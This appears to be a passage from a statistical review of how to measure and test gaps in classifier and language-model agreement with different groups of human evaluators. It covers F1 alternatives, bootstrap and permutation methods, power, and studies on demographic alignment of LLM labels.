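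Bell and colleagues reply that the theorem concerns exact equality, which few practitioners demand. They counted the combinations of error rates and precision that two groups could have, in steps of one percentage point. When they let each measure differ between the groups by up to 5 points, they found many feasible combinations as long as the groups' positive rates differed by less than 20 points. They found the most when both positive rates were near 50%.

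They also searched real data for selections of people that satisfied all three constraints. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the positive rates were 30.9% for female students and 31.3% for male students, such selections existed at every size they tried. For the Ukrainian language exam, where the rates were 4.3% and 10.7%, they found none. The searches used the true outcomes, so they don't show whether anyone could train a classifier to find such selections.

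The reply is convincing for groups with different texts, but much less so for shared texts, where the classifier must also flag equal shares. Writing w for women and m for men, and setting the two flagged shares equal, gives

$$(p_w - p_m)(t_w - f_w) = p_m(t_m - t_w) + (1 - p_m)(f_m - f_w)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two error-rate differences. In the 100-text example the left-hand side is 0.15 × 0.60, or 0.09, so at least one of the differences must be 9 points or more. Both could stay within 5 points only if the classifier's t − f for women were 0.33 or lower, which would make it a poor classifier. If women's and men's positive rates differed by only 5 points, error-rate differences of 3 points would satisfy the equation. Approximately equal error rates are therefore realistic on shared texts when the groups label similar shares of the texts positive, but the theorem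 matters least in that case.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) give a different reply in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*. They point out that scores can be calibrated for each group (so that, for example, 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 turn out positive) while the yes-or-no decisions based on them have equal error rates. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when both requirements concern the same output. Petersen and colleagues would judge scores by calibration and by how well they separate positives from negatives, both of which can be equal across groups.

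Calibration doesn't help much with a language model that answers only YES or NO. Even if the model gives scores, they can't be calibrated for two groups that label the same texts but have different positive rates. Calibrated scores must average to the group's positive rate, and one set of scores can't average both 0.50 and 0.35.

### What the alternatives correct

The table gives several measures for the original 100-text example. Chance-corrected agreement here is Cohen's kappa, which is the share of matching answers minus the share expected by chance, divided by the largest value this difference could have. The share expected by chance is calculated from how often each side answers YES.

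| | Women's labels | Men's labels | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.778 | 0.747 | women |
| True-positive rate | 0.700 | 0.800 | men |
| False-positive rate | 0.100 | 0.185 | women |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.800 | 0.808 | men |
| F1 at a positive rate of 50% | 0.778 | 0.806 | men |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.600 | 0.596 | women, barely |

Separate error rates are the only entries that show the cancelling errors. But there are two of them, and one can be better for one group while the other is better for the other group, as happens here. Both rates also still depend on how clear-cut the texts are for each group.

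Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of negatives that the classifier correctly passes. It stays at 0.85 for the classifier with t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, whatever the positive rate. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing "judges", the models that researchers use to grade other models' answers. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 answers broke a rule. Judge A caught 76% of these and correctly passed 85% of the rest, while judge B caught 57% and correctly passed 92%. Judge B scores higher on F1 and macro-F1, but judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy.

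The argument for balanced accuracy applies to judges used to compare how common a behaviour is in different models. If the behaviour is x percentage points more common in one model than in another, a judge with true positive rate t and false positive rate f will on average measure a difference of (t − f)x. Balanced accuracy is t − f on another scale, so the judge with the highest score shrinks real differences the least. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy picked the one that ranked models best 75% of the time, compared with 62% for F1. Measuring agreement with a group of evaluators is a different goal, and balanced accuracy, like F1, can be equal for two groups with opposite errors. For example, it is 0.80 both for a group with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 and for a group with t = 0.7 and f = 0.1.

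A researcher who wants to keep F1 can recompute it with the same positive rate for both groups. One version, which Opitz calls "prevalence calibration", scales the counts of positives and negatives until the two classes are the same size, keeping the error rates fixed. In the example, the women's F1 is 0.031 higher before calibration and the men's is 0.028 higher after it. The result depends on the common rate chosen, and at 35% the men's lead is only 0.004. The calculation also assumes that t and f would stay the same if the group marked more texts positive. That is doubtful for evaluators, because the extra positives would probably be borderline texts, which are harder to classify.

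Kappa gives random flagging an average score of zero for every group, so it removes the gap that random flagging produces on F1. Kappa still depends on the positive rate, however. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, it is 0.70 at a positive rate of 0.5 and 0.65 at 0.2, and Baygin and colleagues report a fall to 0.014 at 0.001. Collot and colleagues reject kappa partly because it measures consistency between two sources of labels, while they want to measure accuracy against a known truth. This objection mostly doesn't apply to alignment with evaluators, because there the researcher wants to measure that consistency.

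No single row of the table could replace the others, but readers can calculate all of them if a paper publishes p, t and f for each group.

### When the positive rate is the disagreement

When groups of evaluators read the same texts, a difference in their positive rates is part, and sometimes all, of their disagreement, rather than the nuisance that all these corrections might suggest.

Suppose men call 35 of 100 texts sexist, and women call the same 35 sexist plus 15 more. The groups rank the texts compatibly, but women set a lower threshold for calling a text sexist. If a classifier reproduces the women's labels exactly, its F1 is 1 for women and 70/85, or 0.824, for men, a gap of 0.176. Recomputing the men's score at the women's positive rate of 50% raises it to 0.897 and cuts the gap to 0.103. The correction therefore removes about two fifths of the evidence that the classifier follows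 the women's standard, even though it follows that standard completely. Equalising the rates by discarding the 15 disputed texts instead would eliminate the gap.

Adjusting for positive rates is easier to defend when the rates differ because the texts differ, as may be the case for EXIST's evaluators from Poland and Italy. EXIST's English and Spanish tweets also have opposite class balances, with NO more common in English and YES more common in Spanish. Part of an F1 gap between such sets could come from the share of sexist tweets the organisers collected, which has no bearing on whom the classifier agrees with. But the evaluators may also differ in what they count as sexist, and the positive rates alone can't separate the two causes.

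## How much of a measured gap is sampling noise?

An F1 gap is measured on a sample of texts and a sample of evaluators, and other samples would have given other gaps. This variation makes a signed gap less certain without biasing it, but it biases an absolute gap upward.

Suppose a classifier really agrees with women and men equally well. In some samples the women's F1 will be a little higher, and in others the men's. The signed gaps average out to zero, but the absolute gaps are never negative and cannot cancel. If the signed gap roughly follows a normal distribution with standard error s (the typical size of its variation from sample to sample), the average absolute gap is

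$$\sqrt{2/\pi}\; s \approx 0.80s$$

If two independent F1 scores each have a standard error of 0.03, the standard error of their difference, s, is √(0.03² + 0.03²), or 0.042. With no true gap, noise alone produces an average measured gap of 0.034, and about one sample in 20 shows a gap above 0.083. When the true gap equals s, the average measured gap is 17% too large, and when it equals 2s, the excess is under 1%. The bias is therefore worst for small gaps, which fairness methods are supposed to produce.

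The 100-text example from the earlier sections had a gap of 0.031. The standard error of an F1 score depends on how many texts the classifier or the group marked positive, because F1 ignores the rest. There are 55 such texts for women and 47 for men, so the standard errors are about 0.048 and 0.056. The standard error of the gap, s, would be 0.074 if the two groups had read different texts, but they read the same ones, so part of the noise cancels. If the men's 35 positives are all among the women's 50, s falls to 0.048.

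The 95% confidence interval for the signed gap (roughly, the true gaps that fit the data) then runs from −0.06 to +0.12. Noise alone would produce an absolute gap of 0.038 on average, which is more than the researcher measured.

### Why an ordinary bootstrap makes the bias worse

Lum and colleagues prove the upward bias for the mean absolute deviation with Jensen's inequality. Applied to absolute values, it states that the average absolute value of a varying quantity is at least as large as the absolute value of its average. Each group's measured distance from the mean varies from sample to sample, so its absolute value is too large on average, and so is the sum over groups. For the variance they get an exact expression. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group k's score and the groups are independent,

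$$\text{expected measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2$$

One simulation divided 5,000 people equally among 5 to 150 groups. Every summary tested of the gaps between groups was too high, and the excess grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. So a model could look less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age groups even if the true differences were identical.

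The expression suggests subtracting the average squared standard error as a correction. The usual next step, bootstrapping an interval, fails here. A bootstrap repeatedly draws a new sample of the same size from the observed data, with replacement, and recalculates the result. The observed scores already contain noise, and resampling adds more. With s = 0.042 and no true gap, the absolute gap averages 0.034 in real samples but 0.048 in bootstrap samples. Absolute gaps also can't fall below zero, so an interval made from their percentiles almost always excludes zero, whether or not there is a true gap.

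Lum and colleagues tried this on 100 simulated groups of 50 people, all with a true accuracy of 0.8. In 1,000 repetitions, the 95% bootstrap intervals never once contained the true variance of zero, with or without the simple correction. Their "double-corrected" estimator also removes the noise that the bootstrap adds. For a bootstrapped proportion $Y_k^*$ in a group of $n_k$ people, it replaces the squared standard error with

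$$\left(2 - \frac{1}{n_k}\right) \cdot \frac{Y_k^*(1-Y_k^*)}{n_k}$$

which is nearly twice the usual value. The intervals then contained the true variance in 99.7% of repetitions. When the groups really differed, the figure was 93% to 95%.

They also applied the method to Adult income, a standard dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, training a classifier to predict who earns over $50,000. The smallest of eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals for the variance of the true-positive rate excluded zero for both race and age, which looks like firm evidence of disparities, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both.

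The formula is for proportions measured on separate groups of people. F1 is not a simple proportion, and the scores of evaluator groups that read the same texts tend to rise and fall together, so subtracting the full squared standard errors would remove too much. With only two groups, it is easier to bootstrap the signed gap, which has almost no bias of this kind and whose interval can extend to both sides of zero.

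### Hundreds of tweets, 36 people

The intervals for the 100-text example account for the choice of texts but not the choice of evaluators, which may matter more in EXIST. Mohammadi and colleagues tested their English models on 342 tweets, divided into six blocks of 57. Three women and three men labelled each block, for a total of 18 women and 18 men. The women's majority label for every tweet in a block comes from the same three women. If two of them happen to be strict, the labels shift across the whole block, and adding more tweets to it would not help.

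The statistics that Mohammadi and colleagues publish imply that YES rates among their 348 English evaluators have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. If gender made no difference and 36 such people were divided at random into two groups of 18, the difference between the groups' average YES rates would have a standard error of about 5 points. Treating their 2,052 labels as independent would reduce the estimated standard error to only about 2 points. Since F1 depends on the positive rate, some of this variation affects the F1 gap.

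Mohammadi and colleagues report 90.3% accuracy for their best system, with a 95% interval of 86.6% to 93.3% obtained by resampling tweets. The interval shows how much the accuracy might change with different tweets but the same 36 evaluators. The F1 for their smallest group of evaluators, whom they grouped by labelling habits, depends on even fewer people. It uses 97 tweets, but the coverage figures show that only three people supplied the labels.

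Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, worked out how much this kind of repetition matters. The variance of the average of N labels is

$$\frac{\nu_A\sigma_A^2 + \nu_B\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_E^2}{N}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance between evaluators, $\sigma_B^2$ the variance between texts, and $\sigma_E^2$ the remaining variance of single labels. The multiplier $\nu_A$ is the average number of labels that come from the same evaluator as a given label, counting the label itself, and $\nu_B$ is the corresponding average for labels on the same text. For the women's labels in EXIST, $\nu_A$ is about 57 and $\nu_B$ is 3. Resampling single labels treats both as about 1, so it understates the evaluators' contribution to the variance by a factor of about 57.

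### Resampling whole evaluators

The EXIST data include an identifier, gender and age group for every evaluator, according to *AI-UPV at EXIST 2023* (2023), a description of one entry to the contest. Anyone can therefore reconstruct the blocks. Because blocks in one language share neither tweets nor evaluators, they are the natural unit to resample:

1. Run the classifier once on every text and keep its answers fixed.
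2. Draw as many blocks as the data contain, at random and with replacement. Take each block whole, with all its texts and evaluators, and include it twice if it comes up twice.
3. Recompute the women's and men's F1 on the drawn blocks, and subtract one from the other without dropping the sign.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. Report the original signed gap with the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

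Step 2 keeps the texts paired because each text enters or leaves both groups' scores together. Scoring two systems on the same draws would also give an interval for the difference between their gaps.

The bootstrap interval will be rough with only six blocks, because they give only 462 different resamples and the bootstrap standard error of a simple average is about 9% too small. A researcher who has not trained the model on EXIST can use all 58 English blocks, which should cut the standard error by about two thirds.

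Many datasets have no such blocks because evaluators overlap in irregular ways. For these, Owen resamples texts and evaluators separately. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) multiplies the two counts, so if an evaluator is drawn twice and a text three times, that evaluator's label for that text counts six times. To compare women with men, the researcher would draw evaluators separately within each gender but use the same drawn texts for both.

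Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for such data. Owen's version gives intervals that are somewhat too wide, because it replaces $\nu_A$ and $\nu_B$ with $\nu_A + 2$ and $\nu_B + 2$ and triples $\sigma_E^2$. According to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011), the excess usually stays mild even when most combinations of text and evaluator are missing. But the increase is large when a text has only three labels from a group, because 3 becomes 5. In any given draw, about one text in 20 would also lose all three women, and others would have tied votes. In that case it is safer to score individual answers instead of majority labels, or to resample blocks if there are any.

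Petersen and colleagues argue for reporting an interval for each group's score but not the differences between groups, so that an expert can judge which differences matter. Leaving out the differences discards useful information when both groups' scores come from the same texts. In the 100-text example, the intervals are about 0.68 to 0.87 for women and 0.64 to 0.86 for men. A reader who assumed that the scores were independent would put the standard error of the gap at 0.074 instead of 0.048. Publishing the interval for the signed gap as well takes little extra work.

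### Shuffling group membership

A permutation test estimates only how often a gap this large would appear if gender had nothing to do with how people label. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) use one in *GRASP* to study disagreement between groups of evaluators. They shuffle the demographic profiles among the evaluators, keep each person's labels unchanged, recalculate the statistic, and repeat. If only a few shuffles give a result as extreme as the real one, chance is a poor explanation. They chose this method because common tests assume independent data, while two labels may come from the same evaluator or apply to the same text.

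In one dataset, the same 104 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations for safety. Men agreed with one another slightly more than women did (0.187 against 0.160 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but the difference was not statistically significant. Age made no significant difference either. Some combinations of race and gender did stand out. Latina women, for example, agreed with one another unusually often.

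The same test works for an F1 gap, with the classifier's answers held fixed. In EXIST, the shuffling should stay within blocks so that each block still has three "women" and three "men". The p-value is the share of shuffles with an absolute gap at least as large as the observed gap. Using the absolute gap doesn't bias the comparison, because noise inflates the shuffled gaps too.

The number of people limits how small the p-value from shuffling can be. There are 20 ways to divide six people into three "women" and three "men". Swapping the two labels leaves the absolute gap unchanged, so the p-value for a single block of six can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10. The test therefore can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however many tweets those six people label. With six blocks there are 20⁶, or 64 million, combinations, so the limit is negligible.

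A small p-value means that labels are related to gender in some way that affects the F1 gap. It doesn't measure the size of the gap, so the interval is still necessary.

### "No gap found" and "no gap"

A test on a small sample will usually miss a real difference. A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%.

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, audited a classifier that flags harmful TikTok videos. They compared its error rates on clips in Vietnamese, clips in English, and clips whose language their software could not identify. The audit covered 790 clips, but a false-positive rate uses only the harmless ones, of which 46 were in English and 12 had no identified language. The classifier wrongly flagged 4 of the 46 (8.7%) and 2 of the 12 (16.7%), a gap of 8 percentage points. If it had flagged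 one fewer of the 12, the rate for that group would have been 8.3%, almost the same as the English rate.

The p-value was 0.59, but the test had only about 11% power. It would have reached 80% power only if the false-positive rate for clips with no identified language were around 45% to 50%, so the result rules out very little. Subasi and Chudziak did find a significant difference earlier in the process, where they could test far more clips. The system cuts off each clip's text at a fixed length, which keeps 57% of the text of a typical Vietnamese clip and 76% of a typical English one. Subasi and Chudziak did not show that this difference changes any decision, but it is a good reason not to read the null result as evidence of equal treatment.

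The 100-text example has a similar problem. If the true gap is 0.031, a test on 100 texts has about a 10% chance of detecting it, and reaching 80% power would take around 1,800 texts, even ignoring variation between evaluators. On 100 texts, a gap must exceed about 0.093 to be significant, so a researcher who reported only significant gaps would report one at least three times the true size. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to plan group sizes in advance for several measures based on the four cells of the classification table, including when the groups are unequal.

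Some groups are too small for any disparity to be statistically significant. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate the minimum group size for testing whether a classifier rejects one group more often than others. If it rejects 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the difference is significant. They object to the common practice of calling any difference above a fixed threshold unfair, because it treats a group of 10 the same as a group of 10,000. They instead use a standard large-sample test where the counts allow it and a Bayesian calculation for small groups. Both methods assume independent cases, so they would need some adaptation to handle EXIST's repeated evaluators.

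To support a claim that there is no meaningful gap, a researcher should decide how large a gap would matter and then check that the whole interval falls within that limit. If the limit is 0.05 in either direction, the interval from −0.06 to +0.12 fails this test because it is compatible with a gap of 0.10 as well as with no gap. Petersen and colleagues had the same problem with a model that predicts reoffending, which they tested on about 930 young people in Catalonia. Even after they excluded groups of fewer than 100, the uncertainty was too great to say whether the model was fair.

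### Many groups, many chances

Splitting people by age and gender into six groups gives 15 pairwise comparisons, instead of the single comparison between two genders. If a classifier performs equally well on all six groups and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one of the 15 differences is significant at the 5% level is more than a third. A researcher who reports only the largest difference and its p-value leaves out the other 14 comparisons, which readers need to know about to interpret that p-value.

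Holm's correction suits a few comparisons that the researcher planned in advance. It limits the chance of even one false finding to 5% by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. Subasi and Chudziak applied it to their six comparisons of error rates, and the smallest corrected p-value was 0.44. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction suits a broad search for groups worth studying further. It is more lenient because it limits the expected share of findings that are false. Prabhakaran and colleagues report results with and without it, and most of their significant results for the chatbot conversations were no longer significant after correction.

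Neither correction can make up for having too few evaluators. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports 266 combinations of gender, age, ethnicity, education and country among EXIST's evaluators. The English and Spanish data had 725 evaluators, an average of fewer than three per combination. Merging 45 countries into five regions reduced the combinations to 117, with about six people each, and the researchers then dropped the rare ones. Choosing between macro-F1 and positive-class F1, and deciding how to treat ties, also multiplies the number of possible results. A researcher can avoid most of both problems by naming one measure and a few groups before looking at the scores.

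### Group labels on a small budget

Recruiting more evaluators reduces the noise but costs money. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić propose a cheaper method, Perspective-Driven Inference, in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026). A language model labels every text, people from each group label a small part, and the method uses their labels to correct the model's average for that group. Suppose a model calls 40% of texts offensive. If people over 50 label a random sample of those texts, and the share they call offensive is 5 percentage points higher than the model's share on the same sample, the corrected estimate for people over 50 is 45%.

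The method also allocates the budget across groups. It starts with a random batch of human labels and uses them to train a predictor of how far the model will be from an evaluator's answer, based on the evaluator's demographic profile. It then collects more labels from groups with large predicted errors. Because this over-samples some groups, the final calculation weights each human label in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

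Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, with 1,000 ratings for each task and a budget of 200 human labels, and repeated each test 20 times. On offensiveness, intervals based only on GPT-5.2's labels contained the true average for an age group between 12% and 53% of the time, depending on the prompt. Corrected intervals contained it 95% of the time, whether the human labels came from targeted or random sampling.

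Targeting improved the estimates for people over 50, the group that the model predicted worst, but made them worse for others. On politeness, it raised the number of labels from people over 50 from about 9 to 12 and cut their average error from 13.6 points to 11.2. Averaged over all three age groups, the error was higher with targeting than with random sampling, at 7.1 points against 6.4 on politeness and 6.0 against 3.9 on offensiveness. Targeting also raised the share of intervals that contained the true average for people over 50 on politeness from 85% to 95%, but this evidence is noisy because the change is only from 17 to 19 of 20 trials.

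The method estimates average ratings, but it could probably estimate F1 gaps too. On shared texts, F1 equals 2pt / (p + f), where p is the share of texts that are positive, f is the share flagged, and pt is the share both flagged and positive. The classifier's output gives f exactly, while p and pt are averages whose estimates a small set of human labels could correct. The intervals would still need to allow for several labels coming from the same person, because Mehrotra and colleagues treat each pair of a text and an evaluator as independent.

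## Do unadapted language models agree more with some evaluators than with others?

Unadapted language models probably agree more with evaluators of some races than with others, though the difference is small and well supported only for White and Black evaluators in the United States. No stable difference has emerged by gender. An unadapted model here is one that receives the labelling question and the text, with no description of an evaluator and no training on a group's labels.

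None of the main studies reports an F1 gap between evaluator groups. They use correlations, shares of exact matches, distances on a rating scale and some less familiar measures. A difference of 0.05 in a correlation has no fixed equivalent in F1, so the results can't be averaged. The studies can still be compared on which group a model is closer to and whether that stays the same when the data or the model changes.

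### Five datasets and one consistent difference

Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, using 219,359 labels from five English datasets of offensive or hateful text. They asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same questions the evaluators had answered. For each group, they averaged the members' ratings of each text, rounded the averages, and calculated their Pearson correlation with each model's ratings (1 is a perfect linear match).

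Both models correlated more with women than with men in four datasets, and more with men in the fifth, the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Only the two largest datasets showed differences clearly distinguishable from zero, and these were in opposite directions. The 95% interval for men's correlation minus women's ran from −0.04 to −0.01 in Measuring Hate Speech and from +0.02 to +0.03 in the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

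The results were more consistent for race. Both models correlated less with Black evaluators than with White evaluators in all five datasets, and all ten intervals excluded zero. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini and the average number of labels per text, counting evaluators of all races.

| Dataset | Labels per text | White / Black share of evaluators | Correlation, White | Correlation, Black | Difference |
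|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 5.3 | 66% / 34% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 2.3 | 81% / 9% | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| NLPositionality | 14.8 | 62% / 7% | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| POPQUORN | 8.1 | 79% / 13% | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 2.5 | 83% / 4% | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

The two largest differences may owe a lot to the number of people in each average. If the shares of evaluators are also the shares of labels, a typical POPQUORN comment has about six labels from White evaluators and only one or two from Black evaluators. An average of six ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so any competent model will correlate with it better. If any two people's ratings of the same texts correlate at r, the average of k ratings correlates with the group's underlying view at

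$$\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}$$

With r = 0.3, this is 0.85 for six people, 0.68 for two and 0.55 for one. A model that was equally close to both groups' underlying views and scored 0.67 against six White evaluators would score about 0.54 against two Black evaluators and 0.43 against one. The measured correlation was 0.42. The value of r is invented, but the difference is largest in the two datasets where the White average includes the most people, which fits this explanation.

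The result also weakens when the majority label replaces the average. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the intervals in Annotators with Attitudes and NLPositionality then reach or cross zero.

### Why papers on the same data disagreed

Earlier papers reached conflicting conclusions. As Alipour and colleagues recount, Huaman Sun and colleagues found in 2023 that models agreed best with White people and women in POPQUORN, a dataset of offensiveness and politeness ratings. A year later, Johannes Schäfer and colleagues used the same dataset with newer models and confirmed the difference by race but not by gender. Sebastin Santy and colleagues, using NLPositionality, found that models agreed most with Asian Americans on hate speech.

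The dispute about gender is what we would expect if the true difference in POPQUORN is close to zero. For GPT-4o mini, the interval for men's correlation minus women's runs from −0.07 to +0.01, so the sign of the difference can change with the sample. It can also change with the method. Gemini 1.5 Flash correlated more with women when the ratings were averaged, but very slightly more with men (0.44 against 0.43) when the majority label was used.

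The finding about Asian Americans also depends on whether evaluators' ratings are averaged or reduced to a majority label. With averages, GPT-4o mini's correlation in NLPositionality was 0.66 with White evaluators and 0.65 with Asian evaluators. With majority labels, the order reversed, and the correlations were 0.69 with White evaluators and 0.70 with Asian evaluators.

Results on NLPositionality also conflict. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) found that models agreed *less* with White evaluators, the opposite of what Alipour and colleagues report. The two teams made different choices at nearly every step. Alipour and colleagues used 412 evaluators, 62% of them White, and separated Black, Asian and Hispanic evaluators. Brown and colleagues used 1,082 evaluators, 296 of them White, and merged everyone else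 into one group. Brown and colleagues also asked the models whether a text was toxic, while the evaluators had judged the narrower category of hate speech. A model that answers the broader question will probably flag more texts, which favours whichever group labels more texts as hate speech.

### What predicts a match better than demographics

Alipour and colleagues also analysed the labels one at a time, which avoids the problem of unequal averages. They recorded whether the model gave exactly the same label as each evaluator, which it did about 60% of the time. They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a match vary with gender, ethnicity and dataset.

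A second regression added properties of the text and the evaluator. Difficulty measures how evenly a text's labels are spread over the possible answers. Sensitivity is how high an evaluator's rating ranks among all the ratings of that text, and group agreement is how close that rating is to the average rating from the evaluator's gender or ethnic group. The regression also controls for the rating, because the models tend to call texts offensive. One unit of each added factor covers two standard deviations, which makes the coefficients roughly comparable with those for a yes-or-no attribute.

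| | Demographics and dataset | With added factors |
|---|---|---|
| Woman (compared with man) | −0.021 | −0.036 |
| Black (compared with White) | −0.071 | −0.118 |
| Asian (compared with White) | −0.175 | −0.127 |
| Hispanic (compared with White) | +0.049 | −0.045 (not significant) |
| Difficulty | | −1.747 |
| Evaluator's rating | | +1.788 |
| Sensitivity | | +0.499 |
| Agreement with own ethnic group | | +0.251 |
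| Agreement with own gender | | +0.208 |
| Pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) | 0.015 | 0.213 |

The coefficient for Black evaluators stays negative and grows in magnitude when the regression includes the other factors, but it is modest. If a model matches 60% of White evaluators' labels, a coefficient of −0.071 means it matches about 58% of Black evaluators' labels, and −0.118 means about 57%. This gap of two or three percentage points is much smaller than correlations of 0.67 and 0.42 suggest.

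In the regression, the models agree slightly more with men, although the correlations were higher for women in four of the five datasets. This is probably because the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the one exception, supplies half of the labels.

That corpus is also a reason to distrust the small p-values. Only 280 people produced its 109,349 labels, and if the 4% in the first table is a share of people, about 11 of them were Black. Because many labels come from the same person, the effective sample is much smaller than 219,359, and the published regression doesn't appear to account for this.

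Brown and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about difficulty with a different mix of data. They used toxicity labels from NLPositionality and from Wikipedia comments, and offensiveness and politeness ratings from POPQUORN. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash each labelled every text under three differently worded prompts, producing 75,223 labels. Brown and colleagues again measured agreement by exact match with each individual evaluator.

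Which groups the models agreed with more depended on the dataset. They agreed more with White evaluators on both POPQUORN tasks, but more with non-White evaluators in NLPositionality. They agreed more with women and other non-men in NLPositionality, but more with men on the Wikipedia comments. They agreed less with college-educated evaluators on offensiveness and more on politeness. Within a dataset, the three models mostly favoured the same groups, which suggests that the differences come more from the texts and the evaluators than from any one model. On a probability scale where 0.5 is neutral, every result fell between 0.46 and 0.55.

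Disagreement among the evaluators, measured as the entropy of a text's labels, was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model's label matched an individual evaluator's. The choice of model and prompt also affected agreement, but less consistently. Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers who label data with language models need not worry much about under-representing particular groups.

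Disagreement among evaluators is the strongest predictor of whether the model matches them, partly because it limits how many the model can match. The model can match all six evaluators when they give a text the same label, but only three when they split evenly. Disagreement would therefore predict matches strongly even for a model that always sided with one gender. Its large coefficient doesn't show that demographic differences are unimportant, so the sizes of the demographic coefficients have to be judged separately. Brown and colleagues found that these barely changed when they left out entropy, the measure of disagreement.

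Controlling for sensitivity can remove part of the gap that a researcher wants to measure. If one group rates texts as more offensive than another does, and models agree more with more sensitive evaluators, then that sensitivity may be why the models agree more with that group.

### When one group reads harder texts

When groups read different texts, the difficulty of those texts becomes a confounder, a hidden cause of the F1 gap. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) reports that each evaluator in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset labelled about 17 of the 39,565 posts, and each post had about 3.5 evaluators. Most pairs of evaluators had no post in common.

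In an invented example, two groups, A and B, each label 500 texts, and each group calls 40% of its easy texts and 40% of its hard texts offensive. On easy texts, the classifier finds 90% of the positives and wrongly flags 10% of the negatives. On hard texts, it finds 60% and wrongly flags 30%. These rates are the same for both groups, but group B happened to receive most of the hard texts.

| | Group A | Group B |
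|---|---|---|
| Easy texts | 400 | 100 |
| Hard texts | 100 | 400 |
| F1 on easy texts | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| F1 on hard texts | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| True positives | 168 | 132 |
| False positives | 42 | 78 |
| False negatives | 32 | 68 |
| F1 on all texts | 0.820 | 0.644 |

The gap is 0.176, although the classifier agrees equally well with both groups on easy texts and on hard texts. Any classifier that does worse on hard texts, and equally so for both groups, would show a gap in the same direction. Suppose a stronger classifier finds 95% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives on easy texts, and finds 80% and wrongly flags 20% on hard ones. Its F1 is 0.902 for group A and 0.796 for group B, a gap of 0.106, so it looks fairer only because difficulty affects it less.

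A researcher can remove this gap by comparing F1 within each level of difficulty, or by weighting both groups' texts to the same mix of difficulty. Both methods require deciding which texts are hard, usually on the evidence that evaluators disagreed about them. Excluding texts on that basis, like dropping EXIST's three-to-three ties, removes the clearest evidence of which evaluators the classifier agrees with.

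### When everyone reads the same texts

Uneven difficulty can't explain a gap if every evaluator labels every text. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, used DICES-350, a dataset in which 112 people each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The evaluators fall into ten groups, formed from five racial categories and two genders. GPT-4 was the strongest of the five models tested. Its yes-or-no ratings correlated at 0.59 with the share of evaluators who called a conversation unsafe, compared with 0.51 for the median evaluator.

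Movva and colleagues tested for a gap with the same kind of permutation test as Prabhakaran and colleagues, using 5,000 shuffles. The test compares each group with random groups of the same size, which also accounts for the noise in averages over small groups. All ten correlations fell inside the 99% intervals from the shuffles. But the intervals were wide (0.44 to 0.64 for Latina women, for example), and Movva and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from the data whether the model agreed more with some groups than with others. Earlier work had found differences in how these groups rate safety, so a dataset large enough to show disagreement between groups can still be too small to show that a model agrees more with one of them.

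People's agreement with GPT-4 varied about as much within groups as across the whole pool. The standard deviation of their correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 overall and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups.

Many of GPT-4's disagreements were with a majority of the evaluators. It rated 27 conversations safe that a majority called unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given apparently harmless advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal matter. It rated 21 conversations unsafe that a majority considered safe, usually because of a stereotype or because the chatbot had failed to object to a hateful remark. Such disagreements lower a model's score for every group without necessarily creating a gap between groups.

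*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) also uses DICES-350, but with models newer than GPT-4 and a different measure. For each conversation, the test draws three human labels, then makes a second set by replacing one of them with the model's label. It compares agreement within each set using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. A model passes if resampling shows, with 95% confidence, that the substitution raises disagreement by less than 10%.

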